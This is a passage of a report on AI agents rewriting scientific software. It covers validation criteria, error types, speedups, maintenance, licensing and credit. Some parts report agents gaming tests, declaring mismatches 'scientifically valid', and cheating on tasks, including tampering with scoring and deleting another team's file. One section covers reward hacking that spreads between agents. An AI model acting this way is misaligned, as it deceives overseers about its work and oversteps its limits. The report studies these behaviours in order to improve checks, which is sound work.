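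HART belongs to the same family of methods as BART (Chipman, George and McCulloch, 2008), which adds up the predictions of many trees and uses the prior to keep each one weak. Without this restraint, called shrinkage, the trees could fit noise in the data.

Bai and Ho had the agents add HART to the Rust package and compared the result with the original on the bank data from the original's documentation. The data cover 946 respondents, and the model has 14 coefficients. The rewrite initially appeared to do well. Its predictions across all respondents and coefficients had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's. It estimated a difference of 1.91 between the groups of respondents that the example focuses on, close to the original's 2.10 and far from a linear model's 0.11.

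But 11 of the 14 coefficients failed the criterion of 0.25 standard deviations. Out_State, the coefficient of most interest, was off by 1.20 standard deviations. The rewrite was also slower than the original, taking 50.0 seconds instead of 13.9, and using eight threads did not help.

Predictions can be highly correlated with the original's and still have large errors, because correlation does not change if all the predictions are too high by the same amount or too spread out by the same factor. Combining several coefficients in one correlation makes it even less informative. Suppose the original predicts 9, 10 and 11 for three people on one coefficient and −1, 0 and 1 on another. A faulty program ranks the people's preferences backwards, predicting 11, 10 and 9 on the first and 1, 0 and −1 on the second. The correlation over all six predictions is still 0.95, because the difference between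 the two coefficients is much larger than the differences between people.

Shrinkage caused the poor agreement. The original HART adapts the shrinkage to each coefficient, using the covariance matrix that the model is estimating, but the agents had replaced this rule with a single fixed number, leaf_precision.

No single number can suit every coefficient. Suppose the prior is set for trees that change a coefficient by about 0.5. If people differ by only about 0.2 on one coefficient, the prior barely limits its trees, and they can fit noise. If people differ by about 5 on another, the same prior suppresses most of the real differences.

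Bai and Ho tried tighter and looser settings and measured R², the share of the variation in Out_State that people's characteristics explain:

| Version | R² for Out_State |
|---|---|
| Rewrite, tighter shrinkage | 0.063 |
| Rewrite, default | 0.152 |
| Rewrite, looser shrinkage | 0.272 |
| Rewrite, 60 trees instead of 30 | 0.129 |
| Original HART | 0.214 |

Some setting between the default and the looser one would probably have matched the original's 0.214. An agent told to reproduce this number could have found that setting and reported success without fixing the wrong rule. Counting the failing coefficients guarded against this, because none of the settings reduced the count to zero. The count varied somewhat with the random seed, so 11 is only an approximate measure of the damage.

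The slowness had a separate cause. The agents had reused draw_delta, an existing bayesm routine that rebuilds a large matrix in every iteration. The routine's running time grows with the square of the number of columns that describe the respondents. bayesm normally has only a few of these columns, but HART increased the number to 44.

The timings fit this explanation. Going from 44 columns to 94 should multiply the time by (94/44)², or about 4.6. The measured time rose from 4.71 to 21.1 seconds, a factor of 4.5. The routine was good enough for its original job, and a test with five columns would have shown no problem.

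### Results after the corrections

The corrected draw_delta calculates the unchanging parts of the matrix once. At 44 columns, this cut the running time from 4.71 to 0.56 seconds. HART is now 2.6 times as fast as the original.

Correcting the mass matrix reduced the negative binomial model's worst R̂ with NUTS from 1.071 to 1.001. NUTS then produced 1.89 times as many effective draws per second as the ordinary sampler. The choice models' results changed less, as expected, because the bug had hardly affected them. With eight coefficients, the NUTS rate rose from 1.45 to 1.72 times the ordinary sampler's, and the fixed-length HMC rate fell from 1.83 to 1.60 times. In initial tests, Bai and Ho found no advantage for the new samplers in three other functions.

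The largest reported gain is for fixed-length HMC on the negative binomial model, at 5.2 times the ordinary sampler's effective draws per second. But HMC's draws still alternated around the mean after the correction, so Bai and Ho capped its ESS at the number of draws. They also reported tail ESS, which measures how well a chain covers the extremes of the posterior. HMC's tail ESS was only 987, compared with 2,776 for the ordinary sampler and 13,727 for NUTS. NUTS is therefore the better choice for a 95% interval, which depends on the tails.

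Bai and Ho then ran simulation-based calibration on every corrected sampler, with 500 to 1,000 simulated datasets per model, and all the histograms were consistent with uniform ranks. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of means. But each published histogram pools all the parameters checked for a sampler, whereas Talts and colleagues make a separate histogram for each quantity. If one parameter's histogram slopes upwards and another's slopes downwards, the pooled histogram can look flat.

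Calibration tests whether a sampler draws correctly from the model that generated the simulated data, so it also cannot establish that the new HART matches the old one. If that model had used the same fixed shrinkage as the first rewrite, a correct sampler for that model would have passed, even though the model was not HART.

Bai and Ho's evidence for the shrinkage correction is that changing leaf_precision no longer affects R². This shows that the program has stopped using the fixed number, but not that the new rule works as it does in the original. The direct test would repeat the comparison on the bank data and count how many of the 14 coefficients now agree. The case study does not report that count.

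## How the projects checked that the code was right

Every team had to choose an acceptance criterion, a measurable condition that new code must meet, and the choice determined which errors the team could notice. Andrew Ho could check HI.SIM by having a computer compare two files. Bai and Ho needed convergence diagnostics, hundreds of simulated datasets and a comparison with the original HART to find the faults in their extensions to bayesm.

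### The criteria compared

The table orders the main criteria by how far they let the new output depart from the old, starting with no difference at all.

| Criterion | Used for | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-identical files | HI.SIM | Any change in the output | Faults on untested inputs, or copied from the original |
| Numerical tolerance | MHCflurry, most of RustQC | Wrong settings that shift the numbers | Faults in code that the test inputs never reach |
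| Tie-adjusted parity | rustar-aligner | Reads placed or scored differently | Faults in fields outside the comparison; real differences counted as ties |
| Proxy for quality | hifiasm | Stretches of the genome in the wrong order | Wrong letters; mixed-up chromosome copies |
| Agreement of means | bayesm rewrite | Large shifts in an average | Wrong spreads; small shifts |
| Calibration on simulated data | bayesm's new samplers | Posteriors that are biased, too narrow or too wide | A correct sampler for the wrong model |
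| Human inspection | kuva | Unreadable or upside-down plots | Anything the inspector overlooks |

HelixForge and cyvcf2 are hard to place in the table. MinosAI used several summary measures and inspected the files, and cyvcf2 relied on its existing tests.

A stricter criterion is not always better. Calibration is near the bottom of the table because it doesn't use the old output, but it exposed an error in the NUTS sampler that the comparison of means had missed. Byte identity, at the top, requires the new program to repeat the old one's mistakes, as when rustar-aligner reproduced an intron of 607,028 letters in yeast.

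Even a team that requires identical output files may learn little if all its test inputs are small and clean. Ewels found that many of RustQC's unusual cases appeared only in full-sized datasets, and Li and colleagues recommend testing on representative real data whenever possible.

### What makes checking hard

Li and colleagues say that, across the cases, people generally had more checking to do when a project changed more of the software and when it altered or added scientific behaviour. A broad rewrite needs comparisons across several datasets and in the programs that use its output. Where there is no earlier output to compare against, the team has to use simulated data or set some other standard in advance.

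The cases support the claim about scientific behaviour better than the claim about size. hifiasm and HI.SIM both involved small edits to an existing C program, but Shringarpure had to use a proxy while Ho could require identical files. The first bayesm rewrite replaced whole functions in a new language but took less than five hours of engineers' time. Each new plot type in kuva is a small addition, but a person still has to look at every picture.

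The size of a change seems to matter more for locating an error than for noticing it. A script could count the reads on which rustar-aligner and STAR disagreed, so the team always knew that about 10% were wrong, but finding the causes in a rewrite of more than 20,000 lines was hard. Faults in kuva are easy to locate because each plot has its own code, but no script detects them.

HI.SIM is the one case in which the agent built the test workloads and the checks itself. Requiring identical output reduced the risk, although the agent could still have chosen easy inputs. It appears to have tried at least one difficult kind, since Ho's list of changes includes a fix for a buffer-size error that "insertion-heavy reads" had exposed. It is unclear from the list whether the error was in the original program or in the agent's new code. If it was in the original, identical output would have been the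 wrong goal for those reads.

The bayesm extensions are a harder test of the pattern, because HART had a reference implementation with a documented example, and the agents' version was still wrong. Bai and Ho argue that reference outputs did not fully specify the coding decisions the extensions required. This is true of the slow routine, since an agent could not learn from the original HART's predictions which of bayesm's existing functions would be too slow for 44 columns. The argument is less convincing for the shrinkage rule, because the agents could have copied it from the original method but replaced it with a constant.

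bayesm has never offered the NUTS sampler, so the NUTS code could not be checked against it. But Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, uses NUTS by default, so fitting the same model in Stan and the rewrite would have been another way to look for the error. Bai and Ho advise anyone planning such a rewrite to ask whether an objective reference exists and whether the code depends on undocumented choices.

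### Six kinds of error

Most of the agents' errors in the case studies belong to one of six kinds:

- **Silent numerical drift:** MHCflurry's convolutions padded their inputs differently in PyTorch.
- **Simplified methods:** the first HART rewrite used one shrinkage constant for every coefficient.
- **Skipped edge cases:** early HelixForge code mishandled mutations that overlapped.
- **Excused differences:** RustQC's agent declared mismatches "scientifically valid".
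- **Changes to the wrong component:** HelixForge's agents altered the GPU code when the audit was at fault.
- **Work fitted to the test:** hifiasm's agent proposed fixing the size of data structures to suit the development set.

Two groups outside the report describe similar errors. In *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation*, a 2026 preprint from Umeå University in Sweden, Henriksson reports about 40 attempts to translate existing packages into Rust with Claude and Codex over 11 weeks. Henriksson considers 35 of the translations ready for early adopters, although bugs probably remain. The two groups have had some contact, since Li and colleagues thank Henriksson for discussions.

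In the early attempts, agents replaced algorithms with naive alternatives, chose number types that were too small, and called the wrong one of several similar functions. They also changed the order of calculations, which caused particular trouble in HMMER, a program that searches for related proteins, because its results include p-values. If a program reports only results with a p-value below 0.05, a rounding difference that changes a p-value from 0.04999999 to 0.05000001 removes that result. Henriksson restored the original order of operations, which meant giving up some SIMD instructions that would have made the programs faster.

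Telling the agents to translate more literally did not help enough, so Henriksson had Claude write tools that compare the old and new code. All of them rely on a rule that each original function becomes exactly one Rust function:

1. CCC compares which functions call which others, and whether matching functions contain the same constants and logical conditions.
2. tracehash records a short fingerprint of what goes into and comes out of each function. If the same input gives different outputs in the two programs, the fault is in that function or in something it calls.
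3. gdbtv runs both programs side by side in a debugger.

tracehash automates much of what the rustar-aligner team did when it followed single reads through both programs. The rule has a cost, though. It rules out a redesign like RustQC's, and it failed for BLAST, a standard program for searching sequences, which generates part of its own source code while it is being built. Two attempts at BLAST produced nothing useful.

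The tools did not remove every error. Henriksson then had agents audit the code file by file until each file passed two audits in a row, which took about four days for one large library. Later tests on real data still revealed mistakes, and Henriksson calls the tests that agents write "largely insufficient". The translations also uncovered at least three bugs in the original programs, including one that could corrupt memory. The preprint does not count the errors that the translations introduced, so it is unclear whether they uncovered more bugs than they added.

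In *LLM-assisted development of Rust for high-performance bioinformatics software*, a perspective article in *Genomics Communications*, Xu and Qin (2026) describe three failure modes from their own work. Their main example is hickit_rs, a Rust program for Hi-C data that replaces Bash and AWK scripts. Hi-C data record which parts of the genome lie close together in the cell.

In the first case, the agents proposed repairs to the wrong layer of the program. A gzip file can consist of several compressed pieces joined end to end. The new program used a decoder that stopped after the first piece and reported no error. If a file had four pieces with a million records each, the program would read a million valid records and finish. The agents detected that records were missing but kept proposing changes to the code that interprets records, which was working properly.

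The second is an unintended change in behavior when an agent translates a script. The Rust code had the same structure as the AWK script but treated blank lines and trailing spaces differently, so its totals differed slightly on untidy real files. Xu and Qin recommend saving the old script's output for every real dataset and unusual case, and requiring the new program to match it.

Xu and Qin call the third problem "goal substitution". When a test failed, Claude Code found a narrow change that satisfied the test on that particular file. All the tests then passed, but the program failed on a different sample. Xu and Qin propose adding a test file from a new real dataset in every round of work, so that the agent never faces the same fixed set twice. They also suggest checking the model's visible reasoning for phrases such as "to satisfy this test".

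Neither source measures how often each kind of error occurs, and both describe their authors' own projects. But they make it less likely that the errors Li and colleagues report come from a few unlucky teams or one poor model.

### What a passed test is worth

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measured how much test results and expert opinion differ in ordinary software. The study uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A patch passes if the repaired code satisfies a set of automatic tests.

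Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treats that as the highest score a model could expect. METR's raw figures imply that they accepted about 37% of the models' patches that had passed the tests. That is a little over half the human rate, so METR concluded that roughly half of such patches would not be merged.

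The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the problem. An output comparison like those in the case studies should catch many faults of the last two kinds, because it covers more behaviour than a few tests written for one repair. It cannot catch poor code quality, because a program can write byte-identical files and still be unpleasant to maintain.

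The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, which each had one attempt and received no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. Experienced maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had previously accepted, so human review is a noisy measure too.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's maintainers found this fault in only one of 27 problems, but METR had not specifically selected problems that models often fail. HelixForge's strand-balance audit raised a similar false alarm.

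### When agents cheat or check each other

An agent that is rewarded for passing a test may cheat to pass it. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

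Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the best model at repairing flawed charts in the VisAudit study, so skill does not guarantee honesty. Even a low rate adds up over a long project. If each of 100 independent tasks carried a 0.8% risk, the chance of at least one cheat would be 55% (1 − 0.992^100).

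These figures do not apply directly to the case studies, which used older models on different work. Most of the errors in the case studies were not cheating. The inverted mass matrix, for example, was a mistake that an honest model could make. The invalid tests in svb and the excuses in RustQC come closer to what Gray Swan measures.

The MHCflurry and cyvcf2 teams both used a second agent as a reviewer. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a weakness in this safeguard. In 17 experiments with six leading models, agents could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated, because the rejected work had shown them a shortcut. Teams that use a reviewer agent might therefore do better to remove rejected attempts from the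 record before the next agent starts.

It is also hard to know how much cheating a reviewer misses. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them. A scientific team could similarly test its checks by putting known faults into correct code and counting how many the test harness or the reviewing agent finds. HelixForge does this for variant callers, but none of the eight case studies reports doing it for its own tests.

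### Is checking now the bottleneck?

Li and colleagues conclude that validation remains the bottleneck in scientific software now that agents can write the code. RustQC is their best example, since the initial work took days and the corrections took a month. But no team recorded separately the hours spent on checking and on other work, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their assessments of effort rest mainly on contributors' judgement. In the first bayesm rewrite, people spent little time on checking or on other work.

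Some contributors expect agents to need much less supervision soon. Bai and Ho suspect that newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol would have required significantly less intervention than GPT-5.2 did. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that flaws in coding benchmarks are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago. If agents can find both faulty tests and faulty code, they could take over much of the work the contributors did by hand.

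Agents can take over some kinds of checking more than others. They already run the comparisons and write much of the harness. They are also getting better tools for tracing a difference to its cause, which took much of the effort on rustar-aligner. Stronger models should help most with this tracing, because the agent can test a diagnosis by running the code.

Whether a difference matters is a separate question. RustQC's figure for strand orientation is probably more accurate than the old tool's, but a laboratory halfway through a study may prefer the old figure. The programs' source code can't determine which figure to use. An agent could explain the choice and estimate its effects, but someone responsible for the results would still have to make it. Xu and Qin would similarly leave people in charge of the specification, the reference for the tests and the final decision to merge.

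Many of the errors in the case studies did not involve such a choice, however. Ewels had told the agent to match the old output, but it drifted from that instruction. The agent working on HART could have copied the existing shrinkage rule. A more capable model, or one better at following instructions, might have made neither mistake, so the amount of human checking in these eight projects is probably a poor guide to how much later projects will need. Bai and Ho's expectation would be easy to test by giving a newer model the HART extension with the same prompts and counting how many of the 14 coefficients fail on its first attempt.

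## Who maintains rewritten software

Code that passes every test still needs somebody to fix bugs, answer users and keep up with changes in the libraries it depends on. Faster rewriting can make this maintenance harder to organize. A field rarely got more than one rewrite of a program when each took years, but now that a rewrite can take days, several groups may each release their own version. Users and the experts who could check the code then split up among similar programs. Li and colleagues warn that none of the versions may get enough checking for real use, even if the same people could have finished one together.

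Ewels spent a month correcting RustQC, which the agent had written in days. If three groups had rewritten the same tools separately, with only ten days each for corrections, they would have spent the same month in total and might have ended up with three unfinished programs.

### FastQC and its Rust versions

Laboratories worldwide use FastQC to check raw reads before alignment, and it already has several competing versions. Simon Andrews wrote the original in Java at the Babraham Institute in Britain. In early 2026, at least three Rust programs for the same or a similar job came out within about ten weeks. kira-qc, which writes reports in FastQC's format, was first released on 1 February (Lib.rs, *kira-qc*, 2026). RastQC, from Kuan-lin Huang's laboratory, followed as a preprint at the end of March. By 9 April, Ewels had benchmarks for another, FastQC-Rust. A laboratory that wanted to switch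 would have to compare each with FastQC and could not be sure that any would last. Lib.rs lists only two releases of kira-qc, both from February.

Andrews did not want a Rust program to replace the official FastQC. Ewels accepted this and set out to make FastQC-Rust redundant by porting its improvements to the Java version. Ewels tells visitors to the project's home page, "You should probably use the official Java version, not this one" (FastQC-Rust's *FastQC, rewritten in Rust*). Ewels also asks researchers to cite Andrews's program rather than the rewrite, since the algorithms and the scientific contribution are entirely Andrews's work (FastQC-Rust's *Credits*).

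Until the rewrite becomes redundant, it has to keep up with the original. FastQC-Rust's *Keeping pace with upstream* describes an automatic job that checks every night for a new release of the Java program and opens an issue on GitHub when it finds one. Another job runs on every change to the Rust code and compares its output with stored Java output in 18 test cases. These jobs detect differences between the two programs with little effort, but a person still has to make sure that someone fixes them.

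### How much of the speedup comes from Rust

Ewels reports that FastQC-Rust is three times as fast as the Java version. That is its best result. The project's benchmark, FastQC-Rust (2026), covers eleven files from several kinds of sequencing machine, with each program using a single thread:

| Data | Java | Rust | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reads, human tumour, 7.3 GB | 9 min 46 s | 3 min 13 s | 3.0 |
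| Long reads, wheat, 21 GB | 20 min 28 s | 10 min 16 s | 2.0 |
| Long reads, snake, 58 GB | 49 min 37 s | 30 min 21 s | 1.6 |
| BAM file, 11 GB | 8 min 0 s | 4 min 51 s | 1.6 |
| All eleven files together | 113 min 40 s | 58 min 37 s | 1.9 |

The two long-read files weigh heavily in the total. For the short reads that most people run through FastQC, the average speedup was 2.5 to 2.7.

Three changes to the code produced these gains, and the benchmark report states that they come "not from Rust being inherently faster than Java":

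- **Searching for adapters.** Adapters are short synthetic sequences that the laboratory attaches to DNA fragments, and FastQC looks for six of them in every read. The Rust version compares 16 letters at once with SIMD instructions, while the Java code compares them one at a time.
- **Counting letters.** Java checks whether each letter is an A, a C and so on. Processors guess the outcome of such checks in advance to save time, but with four letters in nearly random order they guess right only about a quarter of the time. The Rust version looks the letter up in a small table, so there is nothing to guess.
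- **Reusing memory.** The Java code creates several new objects for every read and later has to clear them away. The Rust version works on the same stretch of memory throughout.

The adapter search made the biggest difference, falling from 35% of the running time to 6%. That change alone cannot explain a threefold speedup, because even removing the step would make the program at most 1/(1 − 0.35), or 1.54, times as fast.

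In April, Java seemed unable to match these gains. Ewels tried each change in the Java code, with almost no benefit. A handwritten adapter search took 16.0 seconds, compared with 12.9 for Java's built-in one. The lookup table saved about 3%, and attempts to reuse memory made a negligible difference. The benchmark report concludes that the Java version is "already close to its performance ceiling".

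That conclusion was out of date in less than four months. In the July case study, Ewels reports that further work with agents has produced the same threefold speedup in the Java code. The case study does not describe the changes, but *Keeping pace with upstream* mentions a separate copy of FastQC by Paolo Di Tommaso, the creator of Nextflow, that runs two to three times as fast.

People who download the official program may not have this speedup yet. The undated *Keeping pace with upstream* lists one merged contribution, a font that makes the charts look the same on every computer. Somebody still had to tidy up Di Tommaso's code and submit it. The faster Java code existed by July, but OpenAI's announcement that month did not list FastQC among the projects that had incorporated the agents' changes.

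FastQC shows that a large speedup from a rewrite is poor evidence that the old language made the program slow. The agents and the people directing them had looked closely at where the program spends its time, probably for the first time in years, and they could have done that in Java. hifiasm and HI.SIM also became faster while staying in C, whereas rustar-aligner, whose original was already well-optimized C++, gained no clear speed from Rust.

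This does not make the two languages equal, because the Java version may use new techniques that the Rust version lacks, and adding them could put the Rust version ahead again. The language seems to matter more for memory. On the tumour file, the Java version needed 444 MB and the Rust version 28 MB, and neither Ewels nor Di Tommaso has reported a similar saving in Java. But libraries can matter more than the language. The benchmark report attributes the small gain on BAM files to the Rust library that reads them, which is less thoroughly optimized than its Java counterpart.

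### Trim Galore, rewritten by its own author

Trim Galore also comes from the Babraham Institute, but its author, Felix Krueger, now at Altos Labs, wanted a Rust version. The program cuts adapters and unreliable letters off the ends of reads. For about a decade it was a Perl script that called other programs, mainly Cutadapt. Krueger led the rewrite, which became version 2, and still maintains the program, according to Trim Galore's *Credits & license*. Ewels and others contributed.

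Ewels's case study gives a sevenfold speedup. Much of that speedup also has little to do with the programming language. Trim Galore's *Migrating from v0.6.x* explains that, for paired-end data, the old version ran Cutadapt once on each file and then went through the results again to match up the pairs. The new version handles both reads of a pair in a single pass. It also starts 12 threads when a user asks for eight cores, whereas the old version could start about 27 because every program it called started its own.

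Trim Galore's home page claims a 60% reduction in processor time, which is a 2.5-fold improvement. If that figure and the sevenfold speedup come from similar runs, the remaining factor of 2.8 comes from spreading the work better across the processor's cores. A user waiting for one sample gets the full sevenfold speedup, while a laboratory that keeps all its processors busy with many samples saves closer to 60% of the time.

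Krueger's involvement prevented a split. Version 2 has the same name, commands and output files as its predecessor, and Krueger promises byte-identical output for the main settings. The one stated exception is adapters made of a single repeated letter, such as AAAA. Such an adapter could begin at many equally good places in a long run of A's, and the old and new versions choose among them differently. Users know where to report any other difference. Other projects soon adopted the new version. The FreeBSD operating system added it to its software collection in May (FreshPorts, 2026).

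The old version of Trim Galore called the Java version of FastQC to produce quality reports, while version 2 has FastQC-Rust built in. People who ask Trim Galore for a FastQC report therefore use the unofficial version, perhaps without knowing it. Even if Ewels makes FastQC-Rust redundant as a separate program, somebody will have to maintain it as a library for as long as Trim Galore depends on it. Docs.rs' *fastqc-rust* lists Ewels and Krueger as joint owners of the package, so the responsibility does not rest on one person.

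### The routes compared

The projects in the report took six routes, which differ mainly in who has to deal with the next bug:

| Route | Projects | Who looks after the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Change the original program | cyvcf2, MHCflurry | Its existing maintainers |
| Let the original author lead a rewrite | Trim Galore | Felix Krueger |
| Build a prototype and return its improvements | FastQC-Rust | Andrews for Java, Ewels and Krueger for Rust |
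| Hand an abandoned tool to a community | rustar-aligner | scverse, with testing by nf-core |
| Publish a separate program | RustQC, bayesm rewrite | Seqera; Bai and Ho |
| Keep the code closed | HelixForge | MinosAI |

Li and colleagues call changing the original package the simplest approach. Users don't have to choose between versions, and people who know the program review the code. cyvcf2's maintainers merged the new build system into the original package. But this approach needs a maintainer who has time and is willing to review a large change. hifiasm's faster code was still an unmerged draft at the end of July.

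STAR had no active maintainer to accept changes. scverse agreed to take on rustar-aligner before the program came close to matching STAR, and several more people have since joined as maintainers. Having several maintainers protects the project against the most common cause of decay, which is that the only person who understands the code leaves, but it does not give the project anyone who understands STAR's algorithm as well as Alexander Dobin does. The team has asked Dobin to advise them, but the case study records no answer.

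New maintainers may also find the code hard to read. Henriksson's laboratory, which has translated dozens of programs with agents, says in *Why are we translating code to Rust?* (Henlab, 2026) that "only AI likes to read code by AI" because it is so verbose. Maintainers who cannot follow such code will have to rely on agents to repair it and on tests to check the repairs.

Because the Rust version of bayesm is a separate package, Peter Rossi doesn't have to maintain Rust code, but the Rust version won't automatically include his future work. If he corrects a mistake in the R version, the mistake will stay in the Rust version until somebody notices and ports the correction. RustQC has the same problem with fifteen tools by different authors.

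HelixForge's users depend on MinosAI alone. If the company closes the service, users cannot run the program themselves or pass it on to a community as the STAR team did. The MinosAI team found several faults in the BamSurgeon workflow while building HelixForge, but the case study does not mention that the team reported any of them to BamSurgeon's developers.

### Other groups rewriting their tools

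Many of the rewrites outside the report also come from people responsible for the original software. In announcing rewrites.bio, Ewels points to Rob Patro of the STAR project, who in under four days used AI to rewrite two C++ programs for looking up and mapping sequences. Their output agreed completely with that of the originals. The company Fulcrum Genomics rewrote its toolkit, fgbio, as fgumi and reports a 25-fold speedup. fgumi handles molecular tags that show which reads are copies of the same original molecule. Fulcrum maintains both programs, so it can decide when users should switch.

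Kuan-lin Huang's laboratory rewrites tools that other groups developed. Besides RastQC, it has released fastVEP, a full Rust rewrite of the Variant Effect Predictor (VEP), which estimates what each variant does to nearby genes. VEP's developers have no control over how closely fastVEP follows the original.

Henriksson's laboratory had a more practical motive. Its single-cell software depends on many older programs in several languages, which the laboratory used to ship together in a container such as a Docker image. Henlab says the builds took 20 minutes and broke when one of the programs changed its commands. After the team translated these programs into Rust, the download shrank from 17 GB to 200 MB and the build took one or two minutes.

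The translation also turned separate programs into libraries, so they no longer have to restart for each cell. If a program takes one second to start, starting it once for each of a million cells takes about 12 days. As with Trim Galore, the time saved depends more on how the programs fit together than on Rust's speed.

But the laboratory now has dozens of translated programs, and it warns in the same post that "every line of code is a liability, because someone has to maintain it". Besides the lack of funding and credit that let older programs decay, it cites a shortage of skilled people who will accept academic salaries. Agents reduce the hours maintenance takes but do not remove these obstacles. The laboratory has a reason to maintain the translations while its own software uses them, but other users cannot count on that.

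### The rewrites.bio principles

Ewels published rewrites.bio on 2 April 2026, the day of RustQC's announcement, as a starting point for discussion. Its main principles are:

- Credit the original authors prominently in the documentation, in papers and in any reports the program produces.
- Reproduce the original output exactly. A rewrite that changes results is a different tool, and users cannot assume that the original's years of testing apply to it.
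- State openly that AI wrote the code, and explain how somebody checked it.
- Benchmark on real data, and publish the hardware, datasets and commands so that others can repeat the test.
- Name the exact version of the original that the rewrite matches.
- Commit to maintaining the program, which includes checking it again whenever the original changes.
- Make the code open source if at all possible.

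Exact output matters beyond any single study because researchers often combine results from public archives, which hold the work of thousands of laboratories. A small difference between two versions of a tool, for example in how they round numbers, could then look like a difference between the samples.

The principles partly conflict. Ewels recommends reimplementing only the features that a pipeline uses, because a small program is easier to get right. But a program that covers only some of the features cannot replace the original, so the community has to maintain both. Nobody can enforce the commitment to upkeep either. People who publish a program after a weekend's work may sincerely intend to maintain it and still change jobs a year later. Ewels acknowledges in the case study that the field has no answer yet to the burden of maintaining rewritten tools.

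Ewels argues that a closed-source rewrite of an open-source tool "extracts value without contributing back". HelixForge only partly fits this description. It edits reads differently from BamSurgeon and is meant to produce different output, but the team used an improved BamSurgeon workflow as its reference.

The announcement drew hundreds of comments on social media and bioinformatics forums. Ewels says many people supported the aims, and some now refer to the principles in their own rewrites. Ferguson and co-authors have a shorter rule: "don't build it if you aren't prepared to support and maintain it".

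Some critics of AI-written code object to the burden it puts on volunteers. In a reply to Scientific Python's *Community Considerations Around AI Contributions*, one participant complains that maintainers "are already struggling with a large number of low quality PRs" (pull requests). Ewels shares this concern. rewrites.bio asks people who find a bug in the original software to confirm it by hand on clean data before reporting it, and never to offer an AI-written test case as evidence.

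Heng Li discussed the maintainers' position in an April 2026 blog post, *The AI rewrite dilemma*. Li, who originally wrote samtools, has a personal stake in the question because RustQC replaces three samtools commands. Li acknowledges the technical benefits of rewriting and the legal freedom to do it, but also the discomfort of maintainers who see somebody else rewrite their work. One defence Li raises is for maintainers to rewrite their own program before an outsider does.

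Judging by Trim Galore, this can work well for users, whatever Krueger's motive was. The program kept its name, its maintainer and its place in existing pipelines. But the defence only helps maintainers who have time to supervise an agent and check the result, and the most vulnerable programs are those whose authors have moved on. The defence also puts pressure on maintainers who are content with their program as it is. Andrews instead refused a replacement for FastQC but accepted improvements. This depended on Ewels's goodwill, because FastQC's licence would have allowed Ewels to promote the Rust version as a competitor.

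### Licences and credit

An open-source licence allows anyone to rewrite a program, but it may limit what they can do with the result. FastQC and Trim Galore use version 3 of the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a program derived from the code to use the same licence. STAR uses the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including in closed products, as long as the copyright notice remains. All three Rust versions keep the licence of the original program, which avoids the question of whether an AI translation counts as a new work.

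edgePython shows why that question is difficult. In February 2026, Lior Pachter released this Python version of edgeR, a popular R package for finding genes whose activity differs between groups of samples. Claude and Codex generated the code. Repko (2026), a retired software engineer, regards edgePython as a derivative of edgeR and asks who owns it. Repko's understanding is that generating code with AI creates no new copyright holder, so the owners of edgeR's copyright would also own edgePython's. If so, Pachter could not change the licence without their agreement. Pachter chose version 3 of the GPL, which edgeR's own terms allow, so there is no dispute in this case. Repko is not a lawyer and expects copyright lawyers to have to work through such cases.

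A dispute broke out in 2026 over chardet, a widely used Python library that guesses a text file's character encoding. Phoronix's *LLM-Driven Large Code Rewrites With Relicensing Are The Latest AI Concern* reports that an AI-driven rewrite was released under a new licence incompatible with the old one, and that the original author rejected the new licence.

Such disputes depend on whether the new code is independent of the old. Programmers traditionally establish this with a clean-room rewrite. One team reads the original and writes down what it does, and another team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from that description. Most of the projects in the report could not claim to be clean-room rewrites, because the agents read the original source code. Ewels gave RustQC's agents the source code of all the old tools, and the STAR team even let its agent edit STAR.

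Keeping the agent away from the original may not be enough either. A popular open-source program was probably in the model's training data, so the model may reproduce passages without access to the files. Repko notes that pyOpenSci, a group that reviews scientific Python packages, raises this problem in its AI policy and leaves contributors to check for it. Repko doubts that they have the tools to do so. The participant in the Scientific Python discussion reports a harsher view from the community, that language models are "License Laundering Machines".

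For academics, credit often matters more than ownership, because citations help them get jobs and grants. A paper about a rewrite can draw citations away from the paper that introduced the method. Henlab is unsure how to list authors fairly on such a paper. For FastQC-Rust, Ewels asks for no citations, which is generous but gives a young researcher little reason to spend months on a rewrite.

Credit can also be lost unintentionally. rewrites.bio asks that a rewrite appear under the original tool's name in MultiQC's combined report, so that the right authors get cited. MultiQC used to report Trim Galore's results under Cutadapt, which did the trimming. Seqera's *Trim Galore* explains that version 2 has its own entry and that the Cutadapt entry now skips version 2's files. The change is accurate because Cutadapt no longer runs. But the new trimmer reproduces Cutadapt's results byte for byte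 in most settings, and a researcher who cites the tools named in the MultiQC report may now leave Cutadapt out.

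## How strong the evidence on speed and savings is

The case studies contain good evidence that programs run faster, weaker evidence that scientists build software faster, and no direct evidence that scientific discovery has sped up.

### Faster programs, faster programmers and faster discovery

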